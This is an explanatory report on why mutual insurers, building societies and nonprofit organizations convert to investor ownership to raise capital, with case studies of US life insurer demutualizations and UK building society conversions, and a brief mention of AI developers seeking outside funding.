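# How the Need for Capital Changes Mission-First Organizations: Insurers, Building Societies, Banks, Hospitals and AI Companies

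## Why organizations without shareholders run short of capital

Most large companies belong to investors, who supply the money and take the profit. Many other organizations have no such owners. Mutual insurers belong to their policyholders, building societies (British mortgage lenders) to their savers and borrowers, and cooperative banks to members who usually have one vote each, whatever their stake. Nonprofit hospitals have no owners. This report calls all of these "mission-first organizations" because their founding rules put a purpose, or a group of users, ahead of investors' returns. The Bank of England counted 93 mutual insurers, 42 building societies and 350 credit unions in the UK in December 2025, and put the membership of the country's financial mutuals above 30 million. In the United States, mutuals collected 44% of property and casualty insurance premiums in 2015, up from 38%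 in 1984, according to *What It Means to be Mutual* (Powell, 2017), a survey for the mutual insurers' trade association.

Since the 1980s many of these organizations have converted to a form open to investors, a change called demutualization when the organization is a mutual. The usual reason given is the need for capital, the money an organization owns, rather than borrows, that absorbs its losses. Powell reports that nearly all the mutual insurers that became shareholder companies cited access to capital as their main motive. Two AI developers with stated public missions, OpenAI and Anthropic, now face a version of the same problem and have turned to outside investors to pay for computing. Whether capital drove the older conversions and whether the founding purpose survived them are separate questions that need separate evidence.

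### Owners, members and nobody

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the law professor Henry Hansmann explained why different industries and countries settle on different forms of ownership. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) briefly restates the theory. He defines owners as the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to take its net earnings. Owners nearly always deal with the firm in another role too, as lenders, workers, suppliers or customers. In an ordinary company the owners are the people who supply its capital, so Hansmann describes it as a kind of capital cooperative.

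On his account, the efficient owner of a firm is the group whose ownership would give the lowest total of two costs. The first is the cost of ownership itself (watching managers, bearing risk and reaching decisions among many owners). The second is the cost of the firm's dealings with all the groups under that arrangement.

Life insurance shows how customer ownership can work better than ownership by outside shareholders. A nineteenth-century buyer of a whole-life policy paid premiums for decades in return for a promise to pay his family when he died. An insurer with outside shareholders had a strong incentive to gamble with that money or pay it out as dividends, because the policyholders would bear most of the loss if the firm failed. Buyers understood this, and until American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the middle of the century, only mutuals managed to sell whole-life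 policies. Savings banks took a nonprofit form for much the same reason. Hansmann's argument is awkward for people who regret a mutual's conversion to shareholder ownership, because it implies that the original case for the mutual is weaker once regulators police the reserves. A mutual may survive for decades after that happens.

A nonprofit takes the separation further by having no owners. Its defining rule, which Hansmann calls the nondistribution constraint, forbids it to pay its net earnings to the people who control it. It may earn a profit, and many nonprofits earn large ones, but it must spend the money on its purpose. The rule reassures people who cannot check what they are paying for, a problem Hansmann calls contract failure. Someone who gives Oxfam money for famine relief will never see the food arrive, but the ban on payouts at least removes the most obvious motive for keeping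 the money.

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, calls *contract failure* still the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) disputes the theory, pointing out that dental practices are mostly for-profit although patients can hardly judge the work, while universities remain nonprofit although rankings now tell applicants a good deal about them. The post argues instead that people choose and sustain the nonprofit form because they care about a purpose. The disagreement matters for conversions. If Hansmann's theory of contract failure is right, better information or regulation can make a nonprofit obsolete, and little is lost when it sells. If the post is right, a sale may lose something that inspectors don't measure.

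Mutuals are also more like nonprofits in practice than they are by definition. Policyholders cannot sell their interest in a mutual insurer and can exercise their ownership only collectively, and few vote. Powell cites a 1998 report to the New York legislature on eight mutual life insurers whose 19,014,820 eligible voters cast 48,702 votes, fewer than three per thousand. Hansmann concludes that most American life insurers have in effect been nonprofits since their formation, run by boards that choose their own successors.

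### Growth on retained profit

A share gives its holder both a claim on earnings and a vote, a combination the nondistribution constraint rules out. Hansmann's *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (1981) lists a nonprofit's remaining sources of capital as debt, donations and retained earnings. Donations are uncertain, and organizations that rely on selling their services, as most hospitals do, receive few of them. Lenders want security and will provide much less than all the capital an organization needs. Beyond some level of debt, any poor year brings a default, followed by a costly renegotiation or foreclosure. A lender could ask for a say in running the organization, but its claim would then be so much like a share that the borrower could hardly call itself a nonprofit.

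Mutuals are in nearly the same position. An American mutual insurer pays part of its profit to policyholders as dividends and adds the rest to its surplus, the insurers' word for capital (Racz 1998). Cooperatives can raise capital slightly more easily because they can ask their members for money.

So growth depends mainly on the profit an organization keeps. Suppose an organization starts with capital of 100, earns 8% a year on it and keeps all of that profit. Demand for its services grows by 20% a year, and its capital intensity (how much it must invest or hold in reserve for each unit of business) stays the same. After n years it has capital of 100 × 1.08ⁿ but needs 100 × 1.20ⁿ.

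| End of year | Capital it has | Capital it needs | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 120 | 12 |
| 2 | 117 | 144 | 27 |
| 3 | 126 | 173 | 47 |
| 4 | 136 | 207 | 71 |
| 5 | 147 | 249 | 102 |

If an organization earns 8% a year on its capital while demand grows by 20% a year, after five years it can support about 59% of the business its customers want to give it, even if it is well managed. It can grow by 8% a year indefinitely without outside money, but to grow by 20% it must earn 20% or raise money from outsiders. Paying out profit widens the gap. A mutual that started with capital of 100 and returned half its profit to policyholders would have only 122 in year five, 127 less than it needed. A 50% income tax would have the same effect on a nonprofit, and Hansmann argued in a 1981 article that the best justification for the tax exemption is that it subsidizes capital.

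A hospital can cover the gap for a while by borrowing to build. An insurer or a bank needs money that absorbs losses, which an ordinary loan does not do. If the hospital borrows the missing 102, then debt, ignoring interest, funds 41% of its assets after five years. After ten years at the same rates, the hospital needs 619 and has 216 of its own, so debt funds 65%, and no lender will let that share rise indefinitely.

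Hansmann had some evidence that nonprofits fall behind in this way. In 1975 they held a significantly smaller share of private nursing homes in states where the elderly population had grown quickly. In the hospital boom of the 1960s, for-profit hospitals gained ground on nonprofit ones in states with faster population growth. He thought access to capital was the most natural explanation, but allowed that managers with no stake in the profit may also be less eager to expand. State-level correlations cannot separate the two effects. In the same article he suspected that many nonprofit hospitals had too much capital. Both can be true, because a nonprofit owes nobody a return on the money it owns. It can survive indefinitely without profit, and it runs short of capital only where demand outpaces its earnings.

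The evidence on access to capital is thinner for insurers. Powell cites a 2002 comparison by Harrington and Niehaus, which found that mutuals held more surplus than shareholder companies and that their surplus depended more on recent earnings. Firms would behave this way if they could not count on raising money later. Powell knows of no study that directly compares how well modern mutual and shareholder insurers raise capital.

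### What each source of money costs

An organization short of capital can choose to grow more slowly. Gore Mutual, a Canadian insurer, did this when its larger rival Economical was preparing to convert to shareholder ownership. According to Co-operatives and Mutuals Canada, Gore's management called the process of listing on the stock market long, complex, costly and risky for a company of its size, and kept to its existing plan. An organization that wants to grow faster has to give something up.

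At first, an organization gives up less control by borrowing than by raising capital in other ways. Lenders have no votes, and American insurers can even issue surplus notes, a form of debt that regulators count as capital. But loan agreements carry conditions, and Hansmann observes that creditors can now often control a company's managers more tightly than its shareholders can. Lenders gain this power when the borrower is in trouble, which is also when keeping to its purpose is most expensive.

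Some organizations sell capital that carries no votes, or fewer votes than the money invested would normally bring. In August 2026, the British mutual Nationwide Building Society resold £100 million of its deferred shares, which are broadly of this kind. Members keep control, and investors want a good return in exchange for having so little say. If the organization doesn't earn that return every year, it can expect investors to be reluctant when it next needs money.

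An organization can also sell shares in a subsidiary and leave the parent as it was. Actuaries were already comparing this with conversion in a 1985 discussion published by the Society of Actuaries. The amount of control the parent gives up depends on the size of the stake it sells, but even a minority stake matters, because the subsidiary's directors must then also answer to outside shareholders. American states later gave the idea a standard form, the mutual holding company, in which policyholders control a parent that controls an insurer with shareholders. Racz thought the laws were flawed beyond repair and risked punishing policyholders and rewarding managers.

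Merging brings in a partner's capital. If the partner is another mutual, the combined organization remains a mutual, though each member's vote counts for less in the larger body. Merging with an investor-owned company is in effect a conversion to investor ownership.

Full conversion raises the most money but gives up the most control. The converted company can sell shares whenever investors will buy them, and it can pay for acquisitions with its own shares, an advantage the actuaries noted in 1985. Shareholders gain both of the rights Hansmann describes, to vote and to receive the profits, unless the new company's rules restrict them.

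### Other reasons to convert

The need for capital does not fully explain why organizations convert, because there are cheaper ways to raise it. In *Demutualization and its Problems*, Battilani and Schröter, historians of the cooperative movement, point out that many cooperatives raised outside money through hybrid structures and kept their cooperative status. To them, the choice between a hybrid and a conversion seems "more a matter of ideology than of efficiency". That may go too far, but anyone who attributes conversions to the need for capital has to consider other causes too.

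Managers may gain from converting a mutual into a shareholder company, because a mutual has no shares or options to give its executives. Powell, writing for the mutual insurers, cites a 2002 argument by Mayers and Smith that conversion is an efficient way to enrich the people in charge. In the crudest case in Battilani and Schröter's survey, five directors of the Madison Mutual Fire Insurance Company converted it in 1951, enriched themselves and let the new company fail. No law prevented this. If managers convert for this reason, the organizations that convert should be those with a lot of idle cash, and executive pay should jump afterwards. The motive should be weaker in nonprofits, because their managers, as Hansmann notes, cannot take a share of the sale price and may lose status or salary by selling. This suggests that nonprofits sell too seldom, but it leaves open whether mutuals convert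 too readily.

Members may gain from conversion too, because whoever is a member on the day divides capital built up by generations of policyholders or savers. That windfall can persuade them to vote for conversion even when the organization isn't short of capital. It also gives people a reason to dispute who counts as a member. At Economical, the policyholders with mutual rights had to vote on whether to open negotiations, through court-appointed committees, with the policyholders who had none.

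Tax and law also affect whether mutuals convert to shareholder ownership. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010), in *The Demise of the Mutual Organizational Form*, studied American life insurers from 1995 to 2004. They found that full conversion was associated with efficiency and access to capital, while insurers that converted only partly, through a mutual holding company, did so to save tax. Legislators decide whether conversion is possible at all. Japan permitted it for insurers in 1995, but the law was so hard to use that the first conversion came only after an amendment in 2000. Such laws often arrive together with deregulation that increases competition, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two. France faced the same world markets but went the other way in 1999, turning its regional savings banks into mutuals.

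Needing capital because of financial distress is a different problem from needing it to grow. The organization in the arithmetic above is healthy and wants to grow. One that has lost its capital has to replace it and negotiates from a weak position, so a promise to protect its mission may be the first thing it gives up in negotiations. Low reserves before the conversion are a sign of distress.

Organizations may also convert to become more efficient. Shareholders with large stakes can remove a poor manager, while three voters in a thousand members cannot, so conversion might produce a better-run company. Studies disagree about whether it does. Battilani and Schröter also list imitation of investor-owned firms and a political mood that favoured privatization, but they concede that imitation does not easily explain why only some countries and industries converted.

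Two tests of whether insurers convert because they need capital gave mixed results. *Changes in Ownership Structure* (Carson, Forster and McNamara, 1998) found that life insurers which converted had more surplus for their size than the mutuals which did not, and that free cash flow helped to predict who would convert. That fits the managers' motive better than distress. It does not rule out the growth motive, because a surplus ratio measures what a company has today, while its need for capital depends on how fast it plans to grow. Jin, in a doctoral dissertation on property and liability insurers that converted between 1997 and 2009, found a lasting need for capital among those that had surplus notes outstanding and only a weak need among the rest. Even where every company gave capital as its reason for converting, it was probably the real reason for only some of them.

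### Who can enforce a promise

Organizations that take outside money often add a mission protection, a legal device meant to preserve their purpose afterwards. These devices vary in wording, but they differ most importantly in who can act when the organization breaks its commitment.

- Members can, where the rules require their vote. American states that allow insurers to convert ask for anything from a simple majority to three quarters, and Canada asked two thirds of Economical's voters. A threshold like this stops little if hardly anyone votes or if a windfall is on offer.
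- Public officials can. Insurance regulators approve conversions, and state attorneys general can attach conditions to the sale of a nonprofit hospital. Everything then depends on whether the official's successors read the file.
- A separate guardian can, such as a trust or foundation. Its tool is often a special share, which has little or no financial value and carries a fixed power, for instance to choose most of the directors. The weak points are who appoints the guardians and who can amend the document that gives them their power.
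- Shareholders can, and sometimes only they can. In an American public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, customers and the public generally have no right to sue over the balance. Shareholders with a large enough holding do, and they are the people least likely to complain of too much profit.
- Nobody can enforce a pledge in a press release.

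A protection can fail in more than one way, so each case needs three tests. For example, a hospital's buyer might promise to keep the maternity ward open for ten years, with a local board to monitor the promise. The test of rule is whether the clause is still in force. The test of control is whether the local board still decides if the buyer has complied, or whether the buyer has filled the seats. The test of conduct is whether women can still give birth there. A ward with two beds and no night staff would pass the test of rule but fail the test of conduct. Conversely, some companies keep treating their customers decently for commercial reasons long after the clause has lapsed. Some organizations fail the test of control before any investor appears. Members of a mutual insurer who do not vote have little control to lose, so the fair comparison is with how the insurer actually behaved before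 it converted, not with what its charter promised.

### Comparing the converted with the rest

Changes in an organization's rules and control can be found in documents, but changes in its conduct have to be measured with data. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because prices, staffing and death rates change for many reasons. Researchers therefore usually use a matched comparison, which sets changes at converted organizations against changes at similar ones that did not convert. If prices rise by 12% at hospitals that were sold and by 9% at comparable hospitals that kept their owners, the estimated effect of the sale is 3 percentage points.

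The method's main weakness is that organizations do not convert at random. The insurers that Carson and colleagues studied were already richer than their peers. Timing can also mislead. McNamara, Jeng and Lai (2007), in *Efficiency and Demutualization*, measured the efficiency of American life insurers in the 1980s and 1990s in two ways. By the value-added measure, the companies that converted became more efficient before they did so, and Battilani and Schröter report that they gained nothing afterwards. Comparing only the years long before and long after conversion would therefore have made conversion look like the cause of the improvement. The other measure, which treats an insurer as a financial intermediary, gave different results, so the findings of even a careful comparison can depend on the measure chosen.

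Studies of distressed organizations can err in either direction. A failing hospital may keep declining after it is sold, and a comparison with healthy hospitals will then make the buyer look responsible. The buyer may also get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Researchers reduce the problem by matching on finances as well as size and location, and by checking that the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the change. Both precautions work only for recorded information. A board's private plan to expand or a chief executive's wish to be paid in shares does not appear in the accounts, and either could affect what happens next whether or not the organization converts.

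## American mutual life insurers, 1980s to 2000s

Prudential, Metropolitan Life (now MetLife) and Equitable all began with shareholders. They became mutuals in the 1910s, after a New York inquiry exposed abuses at investor-owned insurers, and by 2001 all three had returned to shareholder ownership. Zanjani, in *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, estimates that their move to mutual ownership raised the mutuals' share of American life insurance to 75%. By 2000 that share had fallen to about 15%.

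The decline of mutuals began decades before any large one converted, because almost nobody founded a mutual after the early 1950s. Zanjani links this to capital rules. Of the 138 mutuals in his data that were founded from scratch between 1900 and 1949, 114 started where the state required at least $100,000 from a new shareholder company but $25,000 or less from a new mutual. Where a mutual also needed a large sum, fewer than 4% of founders chose to form one. New mutuals have no past profits to draw on, so they were probably hurt most when states raised the entry requirement and stopped favouring mutuals.

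Conversions came later and required a change in the law. New York lifted its 66-year ban in 1988, and other states copied its statute. According to Retirement Income Journal's *The Feeling Was De-Mutual*, a history of the movement, Equitable was the first well-known insurer to convert, in 1992. The French insurer AXA had offered it $1 billion, which Equitable could not accept without shares to give in return. About 37 major life insurers converted in the 1990s and early 2000s, including John Hancock and MetLife in 2000 and Prudential in 2001. By then Congress had allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to combine, and many managers believed that only large companies able to buy other companies with shares would survive.

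The wave ended long ago. ACLI's *Overview* (2025), from the life insurers' trade association, counts 106 mutual life insurers in 2024, the same number as in 2014. In 2024 they had 39% of life insurance in force, 26% of the industry's assets and 26% of its premiums. These figures are not comparable with Zanjani's 15%, because ACLI counts a shareholder company as mutual if its parent is a mutual or a mutual holding company.

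### From board plan to share sale

A conversion starts when the board adopts a plan of reorganization, which state regulators and the policyholders must both approve. New York's statute distinguishes a policyholder's membership interest, which includes the right to vote, from the rights written into the policy, such as a share of any surplus the company distributes. Conversion ends the membership interest but leaves the policy in force.

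Each policyholder usually has one vote, whatever the size of the policy, and a majority of those voting is usually enough to approve a conversion. Racz, in *No Longer Your Piece of the Rock*, thought that a board with the regulator's approval was unlikely to lose the vote. The full process could take two years, partly because actuaries had to work out how much of the company each policyholder should receive. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Task Force on Mutual Life Insurance Company Conversion* became the standard guide in 1987. Its principle was to divide the company according to each policy's contribution to surplus, so the holder of an old, profitable policy got more than the holder of one priced with little margin for profit. Canadian insurers used simpler formulas, such as a fixed amount per policyholder or per dollar of premium.

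Policyholders received shares, cash or credits on their policies. At State Mutual of Massachusetts, which converted in 1995, the median payout was $2,500 in stock. A few states allowed a cheaper method that gave policyholders only the right to buy shares.

When Prudential converted to a stock company, it gave 454.6 million shares to policyholders and sold 110 million to the public at $27.50 each, according to Chugh and Meador's *Demutualization in the Life Insurance Industry* (2006). At that price, the policyholders' shares were worth about $12.5 billion. The public sale raised about $3 billion, part of which went to policyholders with small holdings and others who took cash. The amount raised was less than 2% of Prudential's 1996 assets of $178 billion. If Prudential converted for capital, it wanted the ability to raise money later more than the money from this sale.

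Many of the old policies paid dividends out of the insurer's profits, and shareholders would gain if the company cut them. To prevent this, a converting insurer sets up a closed block, a pool of assets reserved for those policies. Suppose the benefits, expenses and dividends it expects to pay on them, at current dividend rates, are worth $100 million today, and the premiums still to come are worth $35 million. The company then puts $65 million of assets into the block. No new policies enter, and the block shrinks as policyholders die or cancel. If the investments do better than expected, the extra money goes to these policyholders as higher dividends, and none of it goes to shareholders. If they do worse, the company may cut the dividends, but it must still pay the guaranteed benefits, from its other assets if necessary.

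### The mutual holding company

In the 1990s insurers lobbied for a way to sell shares without paying out the surplus. By mid-1998 fifteen states and the District of Columbia had passed mutual holding company laws. Under these laws, policyholders become members of a holding company, and their insurance contracts move to a new insurer with shareholders. The holding company takes over the policyholders' voting rights and must keep at least 50.1% of the votes in the new insurer.

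Racz objected that the insurer could sell outsiders as much as 100% of the equity but only up to 49.9% of the votes. Policyholders had to share future profits with the new shareholders and received no payment in return. Executives could typically buy large amounts of stock before trading began and receive generous options, which the older conversion laws had severely limited. Managers were also safe from a hostile takeover because outsiders could not buy a majority of the votes. The industry replied that policyholders had lost nothing because they still formally owned the company, and that the process was faster and cheaper for small insurers.

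Later evidence gives the capital argument little support. Translational Research Center's *Evolution of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2025) summarizes a dissertation by Alexis Muench on all 85 American property and casualty mutuals that adopted the structure between 1995 and 2023. Compared with insurers that stayed fully mutual, these insurers did not improve their capital ratios, and in the fourth and fifth years they paid higher dividends to the parent. An insurer that converted because it was short of capital would be unlikely to pay higher dividends.

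### Which mutuals converted

Viswanathan and Cummins (2003), in *Ownership Structure Changes in the Insurance Industry*, used logistic regression to estimate how each financial characteristic changes the odds that a mutual converts. Property and liability insurers that converted had a significantly lower ratio of surplus to assets in the years before conversion, and the ratio recovered afterwards, as expected if they had been short of capital.

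Among life insurers, by contrast, those that converted stood out for holding fewer liquid assets and having more of their business in separate accounts, which are pools of investments that an insurer manages for customers who take the gains and losses. Viswanathan and Cummins count this as support for the capital explanation too, but it is weaker evidence, because an insurer with plenty of surplus can still be short of assets it can sell quickly. The large separate accounts suggest that these companies were already moving from insurance into investment management, and their managers may have wanted shares to speed that up.

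Later research separated full conversions from partial ones. Erhemjamts and Phillips (2011), in *Form Over Matter*, studied 108 life insurers that converted between 1986 and 2004. Those that converted fully mainly wanted access to outside capital, while tax was the most notable reason for choosing a mutual holding company. Erhemjamts and Leverty found the same division. According to Jin (2019), in *Organizational Structure, Agency Costs, Monitoring, and Financial Institutions*, Erhemjamts and Phillips found low surplus before conversion only among the companies that converted fully. Erhemjamts's earlier dissertation, *Essays on Life Insurer Demutualizations and Diversifying Mergers and Acquisitions* (2005), also strongly supported the capital explanation. It modelled both whether and when each insurer converted, which allowed for changes in insurers' finances over time and for mutuals that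 might still convert.

These results are in tension with Carson and colleagues' finding that free cash flow helped predict conversion, which suggests motives other than a shortage of capital. But Carson and colleagues published in 1998, before MetLife, John Hancock and Prudential converted. Erhemjamts and Phillips's results deserve more weight because they followed conversions up to 2004 and separated two kinds that happened for different reasons.

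The tax motive came from a 1984 law that limited how much of their policyholder dividends mutuals could deduct. Congress wanted to tax mutual and shareholder insurers more equally. Section 809 of the tax code based the limit on a mutual's equity, so a mutual with more capital could pay more tax. Converting to a holding company structure offered mutuals a way to avoid the limit, and in 1997 the tax authorities ruled that the first such conversion was tax-free.

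### The mutuals that stayed

ACLI's *Industry Rankings* (2025) lists New York Life, Massachusetts Mutual (MassMutual) and Northwestern Mutual, which have no shareholders, among the five largest American life insurers by assets, along with Prudential and MetLife. This suggests that large life insurers did not need shareholders to survive.

| 2024, $ billion | Form | General account | Separate accounts | Individual life premiums |
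|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Life | Mutual | 375 | 72 | 10.9 |
| MassMutual | Mutual | 354 | 57 | 9.5 |
| Northwestern Mutual | Mutual | 338 | 41 | 17.9 |
| MetLife | Converted 2000 | 282 | 133 | 2.2 |
| Prudential | Converted 2001 | 196 | 372 | 8.8 |
| Equitable | Converted 1992 | 78 | 207 | 2.4 |

An insurer's general account holds the assets that back its own promises, and the three mutuals have the largest in the industry. New York Life had $62 billion of assets in 1996 and $447 billion in 2024, about seven times as much. Prudential's grew from $178 billion to $568 billion, about three times. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two years come from different sources and the 2024 total covers only American life insurers. Even so, it shows that a large mutual could grow on retained profit. But three successful survivors are not enough to show that every mutual could have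 done the same, and weaker companies may have had less choice.

Mutuals could also raise outside money without giving up control by issuing surplus notes, which count as capital because they rank behind policyholders' claims and the insurer needs regulators' permission to pay interest on them or repay them. In one case, the IRS agreed that a mutual could leave its surplus notes out of the equity base that section 809 used. Jin puts the limit on surplus notes at 15% of the insurer's surplus. In the earlier example of demand growing at 20% a year, that would cover the gap in the first year but not the second. Jin also notes that, in property insurance, the notes are often a sign of trouble unless a strong company has sold them to investors. Some mutuals combined methods. Panelists in the Society of Actuaries' *Mutual Insurance Holding Company Conversions* (1998) discussed one that had issued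 surplus notes, borrowed and listed subsidiaries on the stock market.

Berry-Stölzle, Nini and Wende (2012), in *External Financing in the Life Insurance Industry*, followed American life insurers from 1997 to 2010. Mutuals raised outside capital less often than other insurers, and when they did, they were more likely to use surplus notes. This fits the usual claim that mutuals have poorer access to capital, but they also suffered less in recessions and so needed less of it.

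During the financial crisis, life insurers raised about $32 billion in 2008 and 2009, nearly three times as much as in the previous five years together. Companies that specialized in annuities raised most of it. Many had sold variable annuities, which invest the customer's savings in funds similar to mutual funds but often guarantee a minimum return. When share prices fell, the insurers owed more on these guarantees than they had hedged. Prudential and Principal, both converted mutuals, applied for government capital and were approved, but then declined it. Having shareholders helped insurers raise money quickly, but access to capital had also let many converted insurers expand into variable annuities, a riskier business that was part of the reason they needed more capital.

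### What changed after conversion

Chugh and Meador studied eleven large insurers that converted fully between 1997 and 2001, comparing the three years before conversion with the three years after. Average return on equity rose by 32%, and premiums and deposits grew about 2.6 times as fast. The share of revenue from individual life and health insurance fell by 8%, and nine of the eleven companies reduced it. Holdings of low-grade bonds rose by 32% relative to capital. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of conversion from that of the markets. It also cannot show whether customers paid less, because a higher profit margin can come from lower costs or higher prices.

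Studies with comparison groups show less favorable results for efficiency. Erhemjamts and Leverty found that insurers became more efficient after converting, but McNamara and colleagues found no gain on either of their two measures relative to companies that had always had shareholders. They did find a gain relative to mutuals, but only on the financial-intermediary measure. The converting insurers had been falling behind on that measure before they converted, so the improvement may have been partly a recovery.

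The evidence on products is more consistent. Retirement Income Journal's *How 'Demutualization' Changed Everything, Part II* quotes Erhemjamts and Leverty's finding that converting insurers used separate accounts more than other mutuals before they converted, and significantly more afterwards. Many converting insurers also cut the sales forces that sold only their own policies and relied on independent agents and brokers instead.

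Converted insurers could use their shares to buy other companies, but having shares also made them easier to buy. In 2006 the British insurer Aviva bought AmerUs, which had first formed a mutual holding company, and John Hancock now belongs to the Canadian insurer Manulife. Property insurers often sold themselves immediately. Of the 39 that Jin studied, 51% became takeover targets in the year they converted, and among those with surplus notes the figure was 80%. Most of the buyers then put capital into the insurers, so conversion brought these companies the capital they needed by making a sale possible.

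Policyholders who kept their shares generally did well. Over the first three years, nine of Chugh and Meador's eleven insurers beat the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The eleven beat it by an average of 16 percentage points a year; Chugh and Meador's figure of 176% is the sum for all eleven. The average was only 3 points against an index of insurance companies, because insurers held up well while technology shares collapsed. Prudential's shares returned about 18% a year in the three years from the end of 2001, so $1,000 of stock grew to about $1,660. Policyholders who took cash, including those with small holdings whom Prudential paid off, missed this gain, which went to the policyholders who kept their shares and to investors who bought shares.

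### Old policyholders and new customers

Existing policyholders were fairly well protected in a full conversion. Their contracts stayed in force, the closed block kept shareholders away from the assets behind their dividends, and they were compensated for a membership interest they could not have sold. They lost their votes, but few had used them. They were less protected against changes in how the insurer behaved. Erhemjamts found that total risk rose after conversion, even though the insurers hedged more of their interest-rate risk. A closed block cannot remove that danger, because if it runs short, guaranteed benefits depend on the whole company. Policyholders in a mutual holding company had less protection, because outsiders could buy a claim on the profits without the members being paid.

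Mutual insurers exist to provide insurance at cost to the policyholders who own them. Conversion to shareholder ownership ended that rule for new customers, and the companies' conduct also moved away from it. In 2024, separate accounts held 56% of the combined assets of Prudential, MetLife and Equitable, against 14% at the three large mutuals. The mutuals collected $38 billion in individual life premiums, and the converted companies collected $13 billion. *On the Lack of Participating Policy Usage by Stock Insurance Companies* (Friesen, 2007) notes that most shareholder insurers don't offer policies that pay dividends, although such policies would reduce the conflict between policyholders and shareholders.

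Conversion did not cause all of this change. Insurers that converted had already used separate accounts more heavily, customers wanted investments that could grow with the stock market, and New York Life, still a mutual, now takes in slightly more annuity money than Equitable. The later costs are also hard to attribute to ownership. *From Long to Short* (Li and Wenning, 2026) found that insurers with more exposure to variable annuities raised their markups on long-term life insurance after 2008 and shifted towards shorter policies. It did not compare insurers by whether they had converted, though conversion had helped insurers expand their variable annuity business.

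Equitable has gone furthest in that direction. *Equitable retirement premiums jump 14% as RILA leads ahead of Corebridge close* (Rosanes, November 2026) reported that growth in Equitable's retirement business came mainly from annuities whose returns follow a stock index. Equitable was also close to completing a merger with Corebridge, another large annuity seller. Based on 2024 figures, the combined company would have had $650 billion in assets, more than any other American life insurer.

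## British building societies, 1986 to the present

Mutual insurers still have a large share of American life insurance, but British building societies gave up most of their share of the mortgage market in little more than a decade. Between 1989 and 2000, ten of the fifteen largest societies became banks or sold themselves to one, taking about 80% of the sector's assets with them. None of the ten survives as an independent company. *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, a University of Kent study by Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell, compares these ten with the ten largest societies that stayed mutual and with seven big banks from 1987 to 2007. All three groups sold savings accounts and mortgages to the same public, so the comparison is closer than most available for insurers.

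### How a building society worked

The first known building society opened in Birmingham in 1775. Members paid into a common fund, built houses with it, drew lots for them, and closed the society once everyone had a home. From 1845, "permanent" societies also took money from savers who did not want a house and lent it to people who did. Mergers cut the number of building societies from more than 2,200 in 1900 to 130 in 1988.

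*Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) describes how the law allowed building societies only to raise money from their members and lend it to members on mortgage. A saver's "share" worked like a bank deposit, because the saver could withdraw it at face value, without gain or loss. Each member had one vote. Over 150 years the sector reportedly accumulated £16 billion of reserves.

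Members had almost no way to get that money. One way to dissolve a healthy society voluntarily was for three quarters of the members, holding two thirds of the shares, to agree in writing. Cook and colleagues think this was a strength, because a borrower commits to a lender for decades and nobody on the lender's side could get rich by changing the terms.

Banks, which had easier access to funds than building societies, moved into mortgages in the early 1980s. The Bank of England's *The development of the building societies sector in the 1980s* attributes the loosening of the rules to this competition. The Building Societies Act 1986, in force from January 1987, let societies offer current accounts and personal loans. It also capped their wholesale funding (large sums borrowed from financial institutions rather than savers) at 20% of deposits. The government raised the cap to 40% and, by 1997,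 to 50%. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Exercising certain functions under the Building Societies Act 1986* (2015) expresses the limit as a requirement that individual members supply at least half of a society's funds, not counting its own capital.

The 1986 Act also allowed a society to transfer its business to a company with the approval of three quarters of the savers who voted, on a turnout of at least 20%, and a simple majority of the borrowers who voted. Most observers expected a handful of societies at most to try it. To discourage people from joining just for the payout, Parliament reserved priority rights to shares for people who had been members for at least two years. Abbey National wanted to give free shares to all its members and took the question to court. In January 1989 the judge called the point "very obscure" and ruled for the society, allowing newer members to receive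 free shares as long as they were not favored over other people named in the transfer document. From then on, anyone who opened an account before the cut-off date could qualify for a payout.

The Building Societies Association, the sector's trade body, keeps a record of what happened to each society that left.

| Society | Left the sector | How | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | July 1989 | Floated on the stock market | Bought by Santander, 2004 |
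| Cheltenham & Gloucester | August 1995 | Sold to Lloyds Bank | Branches moved to TSB in 2013; TSB sold to Sabadell, 2015 |
| National & Provincial | August 1996 | Sold to Abbey National | Absorbed, then part of Santander |
| Alliance & Leicester | April 1997 | Floated | Bought by Santander, October 2008 |
| Halifax | June 1997 | Floated | Merged into HBOS, 2001; Lloyds took over HBOS, January 2009 |
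| Woolwich | July 1997 | Floated | Bought by Barclays, October 2000 |
| Bristol & West | July 1997 | Sold to Bank of Ireland | Branches and savings sold to Britannia Building Society, 2005; closed to new borrowers, 2009 |
| Northern Rock | October 1997 | Floated | Nationalized, February 2008; part sold to Virgin Money, 2012 |
| Birmingham Midshires | April 1999 | Sold to Halifax | Now a division of Bank of Scotland, within Lloyds |
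| Bradford & Bingley | December 2000 | Floated | Mortgages nationalized and savings moved to Santander's Abbey, September 2008 |

The five that left in 1997 held £194 billion, 60% of all building society assets at the start of that year.

### Whether they needed the capital

Halifax, Alliance & Leicester, Northern Rock and Woolwich all cited easier access to capital as a reason for converting. In 2004 a parliamentary group concluded that the drive for new capital, rather than regulation, was the main cause of the conversions, according to *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*, a summary by the law firm Bright Law.

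The societies' finances give little support to the idea that they converted because they needed capital. The evidence conflicts on whether the converting societies were short of capital beforehand. Cook and colleagues cite a 1999 analysts' report that found them better capitalized than the societies that stayed mutual. Shiwakoti and colleagues matched each converter with a mutual of similar profitability and found that the converters had less capital. In the three years before conversion, their median equity was 4.9% of assets, compared with 5.5% for the matched mutuals. The two comparisons used different measures and different groups. Neither shows that the converting societies were in distress, and all of them were large and profitable.

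The analysts reported that after conversion all the societies were trying to reduce their capital ratios. In the Kent figures, the converted societies' median ratio of equity to assets barely moved in the first three years, and over the first five it was 4.5%, against 5.2% at the mutuals. Dividends help to explain this. Retained profit added 12.4% to a typical society's equity each year before conversion and 9.3% in the three years afterwards.

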